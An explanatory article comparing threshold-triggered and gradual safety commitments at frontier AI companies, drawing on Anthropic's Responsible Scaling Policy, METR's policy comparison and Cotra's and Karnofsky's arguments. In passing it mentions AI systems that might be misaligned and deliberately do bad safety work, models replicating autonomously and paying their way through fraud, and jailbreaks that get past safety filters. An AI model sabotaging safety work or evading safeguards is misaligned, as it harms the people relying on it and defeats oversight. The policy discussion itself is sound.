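# Gradual and threshold-triggered safety commitments at AI companies

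## Two kinds of safety commitment

Companies that build advanced AI publish promises about how they will manage dangers from future models. The promises mostly concern frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) and severe harms such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or the loss of human control over AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish such a policy and comply with it, though each developer still defines its own thresholds. A company can promise to act once a model shows a stated ability, or it can promise to raise its safety effort or slow its development gradually, starting now.

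An AI company can promise one large increase in safety work when its AI systems reach some threshold, or a gradual increase that starts now. A company that expects its AI systems to do most of its research one day might choose that point as the threshold, because its models may then improve faster than its staff can check them. It would promise to put far more effort into safety from then on, with AI systems doing much of the work. In an interview recorded in October 2025, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a research and careers organisation, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have some version of this in their stated plans, but that none had specified what fraction of AI labour would go to safety. Cotra favours a gradual increase, while many of the published policies rely on thresholds.

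### The parts of a promise

A trigger commitment, also called an if-then commitment, is a promise that takes effect at once when a stated condition holds. The condition is usually a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability in a model, judged by tests, at which stronger safeguards are required. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, is the best-known example. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes one such commitment in detail. Its condition is that a model could coach someone with a college education but no relevant expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, to a better than 10 percent chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and it must store the model's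 weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

A ramp commitment is a promise to raise safety effort, or to tighten a limit on development, in steps over time or as AI improves. A company might pledge that safety work will get 5 percent of its internal inference compute this year and 15 points more each year after that. (Internal inference compute is the computing power a company spends on running its own models for its own work.)

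Either kind of promise has to settle four things.

| | Trigger commitment | Ramp commitment |
|---|---|---|
| What the company measures | Whether a model has a stated dangerous ability | The date or a running index of AI progress, and the current level of safety effort or speed |
| What it owes | Named safeguards, or a pause until they are ready | More safety effort, or a tighter limit on development |
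| When it owes it | Once tests reach the threshold, or a set margin short of it | At every step, starting now or soon |
| Who checks | Anyone able to verify the tests and the safeguards | Anyone able to inspect budgets, computing logs and development schedules |

Both kinds of commitment are hard to measure. The ideal test of the weapons threshold would give novices the model and some basic equipment and see whether they succeed, but nobody can run that test. Developers instead use harmless stand-ins for the hardest laboratory steps or, more often, question sets that are easier than the real task. Failing an easy test is decent evidence that a model is far from the threshold, but passing one is much weaker evidence that the model has reached it. The Carnegie primer therefore recommends a buffer, so that safeguards are required once a model seems near the threshold. A gradual commitment tied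 to the calendar needs no such test, but someone has to decide what counts as safety work. Discussing a hypothetical law that would reserve half of all computing power for safety, Cotra said that auditors would have to ask each team what it was working on and would need deep technical knowledge to judge the answers.

The early policies mention boards of directors and outside audits as ways to check compliance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed his company to closer oversight by outside evaluators, who work inside the company with employee-like access and verify that it keeps its safety commitments. Such evaluators could check either kind of commitment.

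### A jump and a slope

Write *s* for the safety share, the fraction of a company's staff, budget or computing power that goes to safety work. Write *c* for the capability of its best model, *c\** for the threshold, and *t* for the number of full years since the promise. The promises then look like this:

- Trigger: *s* = *s₀* while *c* < *c\**, and *s* = *s₁* once *c* ≥ *c\**.
- Ramp by date: *s* = *s₀* + *r* × *t*, up to a ceiling of *s₁*.
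- Ramp by capability: *s* = *s₀* + *k* × (*c* − *c₀*), up to the same ceiling, where *c₀* is today's capability.

Suppose two companies both start at 5 percent and aim for 50 percent. One waits until its models reach the threshold, which happens at the start of the third year. The other adds 15 percentage points a year.

| Safety share | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
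| Ramp by date | 5% | 20% | 35% | 50% |

With a constant budget, these two companies spend the same amount on safety over the four years if the threshold comes when expected. If it comes a year early, the trigger company spends about 40 percent more than the ramp company, and if it comes a year late, it spends about 40 percent less. The ramp company spends the same amount whenever the threshold comes, but its safety spending may be far below 50 percent when the company most wants it to be at that level.

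A safety commitment that increases gradually with AI capability would respond to actual progress, but it needs a measure that changes smoothly and keeps its meaning as models improve. One candidate is the fraction of a company's code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. Cotra included this measure in her wish list of things companies should disclose, though she did not propose it for this purpose.

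A company could replace its single threshold with nine, each raising the safety share by 5 points. The result would look much like a commitment that rises gradually with capability, though it would still depend on tests at each threshold. Existing policies have a few broad steps at most. OpenAI's has "High" and "Critical" thresholds, Microsoft's sorts models into four risk levels, and the California law expressly allows "multiple-tiered thresholds". The two kinds of commitment therefore differ partly in how many steps they have and how soon the first one comes.

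### From training to release

What a company promises to pause also matters, because a model passes through several stages and a halt can fall at any of them.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark explain in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that building a frontier model takes engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the machines and oversee training, while researchers choose experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it, and developers track its progress by its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever scores well. This stage teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's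 chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage.

Developers test for dangerous abilities during training, before release and sometimes after it. A serious test includes elicitation, which means trying hard to get the model's best performance with better prompts, more tools or some extra training, because a casual test can miss an ability that a determined user would find. By then, the company's own staff and software agents may already be using the model, which is usually released to customers later. A few developers also publish the weights, and anyone who has them can remove the safeguards.

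Of the twelve policies that METR compared, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development, and the two lists only partly overlap. Under OpenAI's policy, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A company that halts only release can still use the model for its own research. Cotra pointed out that internal use alone could be dangerous if a model good at AI research sped up the next round of development before outsiders knew the model existed.

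Anthropic supplied examples at two earlier stages in November 2026. It disclosed a delay in training, which Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable, though it may still use it for safety research. Anthropic calls this a "first small step towards a speed limit", as Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

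Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

### Safety share and speed

A ramp can raise the safety share or lower the speed of development. The two are easy to confuse, partly because companies announce them together. Anthropic announced in November that it was delaying its next model by six weeks and moving more than 100 staff to safety, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The delay slows development, while the staff moves raise the safety share.

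The share of computing power a company gives to safety and the speed of its development interact. If the company raises that share from 10 to 50 percent, the share left for everything else falls from 90 to 50 percent, and capability research should slow. But if its total computing power doubles in the meantime from 100 units to 200, the amount left for everything else rises from 90 units to 100, and development can speed up even though the safety share has quintupled. By contrast, a waiting period delays the use of a new model without moving anyone to safety work. Whether companies keep one kind of promise is therefore weak evidence of whether they keep the other, and a measured effect on speed cannot be used as a measure of the effect on the share.

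In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) compare three measures: moving computing power away from capability research, delaying the use of new models, and capping pretraining. The first changes the safety share if the computing power goes to safety work, and the other two affect speed. They argue that all three leave an overhang, meaning unused progress or capacity that a company could quickly draw on if the limit lapsed.

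A speed limit is a ramp only if it tightens over time, so a fixed delay of 14 days after every new model is a flat rule. Amodei has said that the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), and a published schedule for that growth would make it a ramp. He has proposed a delay of 60 to 90 days for the industry, as Gould and Bostock (2026) note in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

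In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limiting the speed of AI development in steps. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not train past it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Further limits would follow, described as "successive limits" in the passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Each limit works as a trigger, while the series as a whole paces development. The proposal covers what companies would measure and what they would have to do, but not yet who would check. Larsen and colleagues observe that Pachocki did not name an adjudicator.

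### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, with less and less human work in each round. In its full form, an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Favaro and Clark describe Anthropic's own progress toward it. Until 2023 people wrote the code; then chatbots supplied snippets, coding agents edited whole files, and by 2026 agents were running code and handing hours of work to other agents. By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase. Claude remained much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had put the chance of a model fully training its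 successor by the end of 2028 at over 60 percent.

The last stretch of automation could matter so much because the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Favaro and Clark apply to organisations. If AI does a fraction *p* of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole process runs at most 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. This limit is 5 times at 80 percent automation, 10 times at 90 percent and 100 times at 99 percent. Real gains would be smaller because experiments need computing power and somebody has to review the output. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

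None of this is certain to continue. Anthropic describes three possible futures: progress stalls, which it thinks is unlikely; AI does most of the work under human direction; or AI takes over the whole process. If progress stalls, a commitment triggered by full automation might never take effect, while one that increases on set dates would keep increasing towards its maximum.

In the fast take-off Cotra describes, once AI has automated AI research, the progress people had expected over ten years might arrive in one or two, or even in six months. If progress is ten times faster, a ramp that adds 15 points a year adds only 1.5 points for each year's worth of progress at the old pace. A trigger company that needs three months to move its staff and computing power to safety would take two and a half years' worth of progress to do it.

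## The case for safeguards triggered by capability thresholds

The main argument for trigger commitments is that a company can make one without settling when AI will become dangerous, a question on which people who study AI disagree widely. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and has worked at Anthropic full time since January 2025, set out the argument in the Carnegie Endowment primer in 2024. Someone who expects a dangerous ability next year can support a promise of strong safeguards for any model that has it, because they expect the safeguards to arrive soon. Someone who expects the ability in thirty years, or never, can support it too, because they expect the promise to require little beyond some testing. Chris Painter, then METR's policy director, observed in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that debates about AI policy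 often turn into clashes of intuition about the speed of progress. With a threshold, the two sides can instead discuss a specific danger, a test and a response.

This agreement is limited, because both sides still have to accept where the threshold lies and how much doubt the tests may leave. Karnofsky concedes that nobody will ever completely rule out a dangerous ability in a model, so people who think the risk is huge and imminent will probably find the approach too lax. He also thinks the approach is poorly suited to some risks, especially those that build up over many small incidents.

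Trigger commitments also spare companies the cost of protecting against dangers their models do not pose, since a model without the dangerous ability needs little besides testing. Some of the cost of safeguards still comes early, because they take a long time to build. Karnofsky counts this as a benefit because a company can forecast when the ability will arrive and plan its hiring backwards from that date. He quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams, including security and red teaming, had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next threshold.

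Painter described a similar effect at other companies. Leaders who see product development as central to the firm start to realise that missing safeguards could one day delay the next model, so they hire more people to work on them. Painter gave no figures, and METR helps companies write these policies, so this is an interested party's impression. The work can also come all at once. One person told Painter that a 30-person startup might have to halt its research and move the whole team to security.

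Finally, a trigger commitment can be specific enough for outsiders to check, unlike a promise to take safety seriously. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked companies to state which observed abilities would make further scaling unsafe, which protections they would need, how they would catch early warning signs and how they would respond. An outsider can then ask whether a model showed the ability and whether the company had the safeguard ready.

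### Threat, tripwire and test

Karnofsky's main example is about chemical and biological weapons. It starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI system could lead to a catastrophe. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons on a modest budget. They might be able to guide a novice remotely, but even fewer people would want to use their expertise this way. A sufficiently capable model would give every user an expert adviser. Parts of this account are uncertain, and Karnofsky notes that tight controls on key materials and DNA synthesis could keep the weapons out of reach even with expert advice.

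The tripwire is the ability that would make the threat real, in this case coaching a novice through making and releasing such a weapon. Karnofsky does not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic, but he offers COVID-19, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one reference point.

Next, the developer needs a test. The ideal experiment would measure how much the model adds by including a control group with search engines and textbooks but no AI model, but nobody can run it. Karnofsky suggests a safer version in which a human expert plays the part of a future model. Participants would attempt harmless laboratory tasks, and some of them could consult the expert over Slack. The transcripts would show which steps are hardest and where advice helps most. Test designers could then turn the transcripts into quick automated questions, such as asking a model to diagnose what went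 wrong from a photograph of a participant's work.

Tests can underestimate or overestimate a model's capabilities. A model may score badly because its safety training makes it refuse questions it could answer. Anthropic (2023) committed to guarding against this error in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. A model may also score well because it has memorised similar questions from the internet, so test designers try to keep their questions offline.

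### The safety margin

Under its first policy, Anthropic would test for the next level of dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even partway through training, and also every three months. Effective compute counts better methods as extra computing power, so doubling both computing power and training efficiency raises it fourfold. Anthropic aimed for the tests to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from being dangerous.

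A sixfold margin means that a model becomes dangerous at six times the effective compute at which the tests first give a warning. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just below the warning level, sees no warning, and tests it again after effective compute has grown fourfold. The warning then comes at about two-thirds of the dangerous level, so effective compute can still grow by half before the model becomes dangerous. This room allows training to continue while the tests run. If Anthropic tested only after every tenfold increase, the model could be close to ten times the warning level by the next test, far past the dangerous level.

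The arithmetic works, but it requires an estimate of *D*, and nobody had trained a model that dangerous. Anthropic also warned that a half-trained model may lack abilities that later fine-tuning would bring out, and that performance may not rise in step with compute during training. The three-month rule covers gains from fine-tuning and better tools, but it limits only the time between tests, and a model could improve a great deal in three months. By 2025 Anthropic had lengthened this interval to six months. METR quotes the company's explanation that it used calendar time because it had no more precise way to measure these gains. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to test for loss of control every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold.

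Anthropic also set out how it would respond to a warning. If the security measures for the next level were ready, it would activate them and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and study the model. If the test was too cautious, the company would write a new one, amend the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the dangerous level, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to its weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. Even in this first version, a warning led to an investigation, and Anthropic's own staff would decide whether the warning was correct.

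### Safeguards and the pause

The safeguards in the Carnegie primer have to withstand theft of the weights and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A red team, whose members attack the system on purpose, tests the protection against jailbreaks by trying to extract the advice, and approves the safeguards only if it can't. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic expected world-class experts to spend many dozens of hours on this work for each topic. To protect the weights, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both drew on guidelines from RAND, an American research institute, that set out the security needed against different kinds of attacker. The lower levels correspond to ordinary commercial practice, and the higher ones are meant to stop or slow attacks by states.

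A company that reaches the tripwire without these safeguards has to stop, which in Karnofsky's version probably means pausing further development once warning signs appear. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement that followed the company's first policy, describes the commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Anthropic had also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training.

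### What twelve companies adopted

METR's comparison of December 2025 shows how much of this mechanism had spread. It checks each of the twelve policies for nine elements.

| Element | Policies that include it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
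| Set times for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation of abilities during tests | 7 |

Every company promised some safeguards, but fewer said what would trigger them, and fewer still committed to testing hard enough to find out what a model could do. Only six policies had all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. Anthropic's entry describes the version in force at the time, which included a promise to pause that the company removed in February 2026.

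The counts also group strong and weak language together. Microsoft's policy, for example, commits the company to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. NVIDIA is counted as having conditions for halting development because its policy mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Some numerical thresholds are not very demanding. One of xAI's conditions for releasing a system was a dishonesty rate below 50% on the MASK test. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a person he designates makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains.

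The companies agree more on which dangers to list than on how to respond to them. METR found that the most commonly listed were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Painter has come to worry more about automated research than about autonomous replication, in which a model spreads across the internet and pays for its own operation through fraud. If AI systems can improve themselves, it becomes very hard to put an upper limit on their other abilities. Google DeepMind's policy recommends stronger security at the automated-research threshold than at any of its others, but adds that the whole field would have to adopt it.

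### Urgency without an ironclad promise

Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that the company published in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that in 2023 he had hoped such policies would make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and build agreement about which risks were real and what would reduce them. He writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal.

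A company can achieve the first of these goals without making an unbreakable promise. Once it has publicly linked a standard to safety, falling short would be embarrassing, and Karnofsky expects companies to work hard to avoid that. A declared goal also helps staff in a large organisation. If everyone knows the leadership supports it, anyone whose decision might endanger it can expect questions and perhaps a complaint to senior management.

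Karnofsky's best example is Anthropic's work on filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized the filters largely because the policy required protection against jailbreaks. Other teams had to build them into the company's products, keep their cost down and deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. Partners that sold access to the models had to run the same filters. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, only some teams would have prioritized this work, and the protection would have been weak.

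That is an insider's judgement about what would otherwise have happened, and it is hard to test. Some other companies later built similar filters, so Anthropic might have done so anyway, but the others may have been following its lead. The filters' effectiveness is also disputed. One critic who commented on Karnofsky's post estimated that roughly ten hours of effort would jailbreak essentially any model, which would barely delay a serious attacker, but admitted to spending only about five hours on the question. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether the result justified all the effort, but he thinks it proves that such a policy can get a company to do safety work it would otherwise neglect.

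The same experience convinced Karnofsky that goals create urgency only when they are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's next set of thresholds seemed to require protecting its weights against state-backed attackers, and its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in that time without pausing development or slowing it almost to a halt. He found that the earlier focus and urgency had gone. Staff could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

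The hope of influencing regulation has partly come true. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that California, New York and the European Union then began to require companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. But Karnofsky points out that no law has come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. In his experience, policymakers care a great deal about whether a practice would slow the industry down, and find it much easier to require something that developers already do. Voluntary policies can therefore give lawmakers a model for the less burdensome safeguards, but they do less to bring about requirements for burdensome ones.

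### When tests give no clear answer

The approach assumes that someone can tell when a model has reached a threshold, but Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

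Karnofsky calls the gap between these two kinds of evidence the "grey zone". In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. OpenAI has faced similar uncertainty. In a passage METR quotes, it described pre-safeguard versions of its deep research system as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

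Tests of AI research ability can also become too easy for models. METR built a set of research tasks meant to take a human expert about eight hours, and AI models did roughly as well on them as people did in their first two hours. Painter warned in early 2025 that models might soon master even tasks of that length, which would make it much harder for companies to show that their models lacked a dangerous ability. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability no longer gave useful results because its models did too well on them. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

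The simplest answer from defenders of thresholds is to treat doubt as a reason to act, as Anthropic did in May 2025. A company that applies safeguards once it can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a threshold does not need to prove that the model has crossed it. Anthropic found that this worked inside the company, where it had the resources to apply the safeguards. But the company's uncertainty gave rivals and governments little reason to follow.

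Acting on doubt also gets harder as the required response becomes more drastic. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models had not crossed them, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Even so, the more a company would lose by declaring a threshold crossed, the more room self-interest has to influence how it interprets an ambiguous test.

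Outside review can limit that pressure. Painter wanted independent experts to examine whether companies had established an upper limit on a model's abilities or had only reported interesting test results. METR has since done this kind of work. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, which had access to some non-public material, found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Reviewers must still use judgement, but they do not face the same commercial consequences as the company.

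A company can also assume that its model has the dangerous ability and try to show that its controls would prevent harm. Painter expected the field to move in this direction, but worried that it would move too slowly. In that case companies might keep making half-hearted arguments that their models were not capable enough to be dangerous.

Painter also suggested basing triggers on other evidence, such as incident reports or how much a company uses AI in its own research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now takes a similar approach to automated AI research. The company will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. For instance, if effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, doubling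 the rate of progress would mean growth of about 81-fold.

These conditions are easier to connect to the danger than a score on a set of tasks, but somebody still has to estimate how fast progress would have been without automation and judge how much of the increase automation explains. They may also give less warning. The previous policy had an earlier threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), and Anthropic dropped it in the rewrite. The company can act on a forecast that progress will double, without waiting to observe it, but the forecast could be wrong. Anthropic suggests that it may make sense to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards.

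## The case for raising safety effort gradually

A company that added earlier thresholds with milder safeguards would already be moving toward a gradual commitment. Cotra's argument for going further concerns the leading companies' shared plan to redirect AI labour to safety once AI can do most AI research. She is fairly optimistic about the plan itself but doubts that the companies will carry it out. When she gave her 80,000 Hours interview, she was a senior adviser at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), where she had led the funding of technical safety research. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, writes in his summary that she has since joined METR.

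### Why the shift to safety might not happen

Cotra expects that, by default, nearly all the labour of AI systems that can do AI research will go into building better AI. Under the plan, a company would redirect as much of that labour as possible to protective work. This includes alignment, which means making the next generation of models honest and willing to follow human direction. It also includes strengthening society's defences, such as by patching software before attackers find the flaws or preparing for new diseases.

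This can only work if there is a period when AI is good enough to transform safety research but not yet beyond control. Cotra thinks the period would have to last at least six months or a year, and that companies would have to see it coming. The AI systems might also be excellent at AI research but poor at everything else, or they might be misaligned and deliberately do bad safety work. She takes these possibilities seriously, but thinks the most likely failure is that companies don't move much of their AI labour to safety.

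Suppose a company has AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very capable people. Cotra guesses that, without much firmer commitments than companies have made so far, perhaps only 100 of them would be working on safety. That might still be more than the company's previous human safety staff, but it would be very little given how fast everything else would be moving. It would be 0.1 percent of the total, whereas a company that held its safety share at 5 percent would have 5,000. The share could fall this far without the company cutting a single safety job, if nearly all the new labour went to capability research.

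Competition is one reason to expect this. Rivals would be pressing hardest when the plan calls for restraint, and they could catch up with a leader that slowed down alone. Another reason is how organisations make decisions. Wiblin suggested that a company might spend the whole period debating what to do, and Cotra agreed that any plan requiring a large corporation to be "super discontinuous" faces "big headwinds".

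Cotra used her own employer, Open Philanthropy, as an example of organisational inertia, though she cited no research on the subject. A junior employee there would usually find a possible grant and persuade a manager, who then persuaded someone more senior, sometimes through four layers. Nobody would want a junior employee to decide whether to spend a billion dollars on AI labour, and Cotra did not know what process should replace this one. She also worried that AI might become excellent at mathematics or safety research while staying poor at grantmaking, so staff would not see from their own work that it was time to spend heavily. AI companies should find it easier to notice, since their engineers use the models every day, but they have far more people and money to redirect.

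Cotra would therefore like companies to raise the safety share of their internal inference compute smoothly as AI improves, so that the last jump doesn't have to be huge. She thinks they have a much better chance if they step it up on "some kind of schedule", though she did not propose figures.

Gradual increases in safety effort can follow a calendar or a measure of capability, and the choice matters. In the interview, Cotra expected AI that beats the best human experts at any task done remotely on a computer to arrive in the early 2030s. A few months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her January software engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative. A company that had based its calendar on her earlier expectations might well have been raising its safety share too slowly, while a schedule tied to capability would have sped up automatically.

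### What companies would report

Cotra also wants companies to report how they divide staff work, internal AI inference and fine-tuning effort between safety and capabilities. A report on staff alone could easily mislead, because a company might hire safety researchers for years while giving nearly all its AI labour to capability teams. She added that the reports would have to be honest and must not create perverse incentives, which is hard when a company can relabel its projects.

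Some of this reporting now exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research took about 12 percent. One week of data from one company cannot show whether the safety share is rising, but it could be a starting point for a gradual increase.

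Outsiders have also seen more than companies publish. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it non-public information, including how they use their models internally. Cotra would prefer published figures to ones that only a government agency sees. She doubts that an office of ten or even fifty people could interpret the evidence quickly enough, or persuade everyone else if it raised an alarm.

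### From 5 to 50 percent

A hypothetical company illustrates what a gradual shift can avoid. It has 100 units of compute and gives 5 to safety and 95 to capabilities. Its total compute grows by 25 percent a quarter, and it wants to raise the safety share to 50 percent.

If the company does this in a single quarter, its total grows to 125 units and each side gets 62.5. Compute for capabilities falls from 95 units to 62.5, or by about 34 percent. Teams would have to cancel experiments or give up machines. The company could instead take eight equal steps of 5.625 percentage points, one a quarter:

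| Quarter | Total compute | Safety share | Compute for safety | Compute for capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 5% | 5 | 95 |
| 1 | 125 | 10.625% | 13 | 112 |
| 2 | 156 | 16.25% | 25 | 131 |
| 3 | 195 | 21.875% | 43 | 153 |
| 4 | 244 | 27.5% | 67 | 177 |
| 5 | 305 | 33.125% | 101 | 204 |
| 6 | 381 | 38.75% | 148 | 234 |
| 7 | 477 | 44.375% | 212 | 265 |
| 8 | 596 | 50% | 298 | 298 |

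(The figures are rounded to whole units, apart from the shares.)

Compute for capabilities now rises every quarter, so no capability team has to lose any. The general rule is simple. If the safety share goes from *s* to *s′* while total compute grows by a fraction *g*, compute for capabilities does not fall as long as

*g* ≥ (*s′* − *s*) / (1 − *s′*).

For the single jump, the right-hand side is 0.45/0.5, so the company would need to grow 90 percent in the quarter. The last of the eight steps is the hardest, and it needs growth of only 11.25 percent. At this rate of growth, the company could also take less than two years, since four equal steps are the fewest that would avoid any cut.

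The example depends heavily on the growth rate. If total compute doubles in a quarter to 200 units, even an immediate jump to 50 percent for safety leaves capabilities work with 100 units, slightly more than before.

This is awkward for Cotra's argument, because AI labour could grow extremely fast just when she expects companies to fail. Tom Davidson, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, gave a rough calculation in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. He considered AI that could do all the cognitive work of AI researchers, running on the same chips that had trained it. In his example, the chips could run 40 million forward passes a second (a forward pass is one run through the model's calculations). Even if it took a thousand passes to match one second of human work, that would equal about 40,000 people working around the clock. AI companies had hundreds of people doing this work at the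 time. The company could assign half of the new labour to safety without taking staff or resources away from existing work.

Managers would still feel the loss, though. When total compute doubles, the capability teams would get 100 units after the jump, instead of the 190 they would have had under the old split. If rivals are using all their new compute to build better models, getting slightly more than last quarter would do little to reassure managers. A fast-growing company doesn't need to take machines away from teams, but it still faces the competitive pressure that Cotra described.

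The gradual shift also leaves less compute for capabilities. A company that kept its safety share at 5 percent for seven quarters and jumped to 50 percent in the eighth would finish with the same split as the company in the table, 298 units each for safety and capabilities. Over the two years, though, the gradual company gives capabilities about 25 percent less compute in total and safety about 2.3 times as much. Its capability teams miss out on growth instead of taking a sudden cut, which is probably easier to manage, but the company could still lose ground to rivals.

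Real companies also use compute to serve customers, and they can divert some of it to safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking compute from capability research delays the better models that customers would eventually get, while taking it from customers reduces their service now. Which loss is smaller depends on how much customers stand to gain when the period of rapid progress ends. A company could therefore keep a promise to raise the safety share of its compute without slowing capability research, if it serves its customers less.

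### Proposals for a schedule

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, proposes in *How to pace the US frontier* that the American government require each leading company to devote a minimum share of its compute to safety research, starting at about 5 percent and later rising to about 25 percent. The starting share is meant to be low enough to be tolerable even if the companies effectively used all of it on capabilities. They would have to publish the results and most of the code, so a company that used this compute for capability research would supply all the compute but share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors would adjust the rules until the work produced safety progress without too much capability progress, and only then would the minimum rise.

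The date of the increase depends on whether the first stage is working. This guards against a weakness of Cotra's schedule, which could keep adding compute to a programme that was achieving nothing. But companies could also use this condition to delay, by arguing indefinitely that the first stage needs more adjustment. The group recommends starting a pilot now, with a minimum of 5 to 20 percent.

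*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a LessWrong post, instead ties safety's share of compute to AI capability. It proposes that companies give 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score, and more as the score rises further. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169, and the AI Futures Project's model estimates that AI will outperform top experts at a score of about 210.

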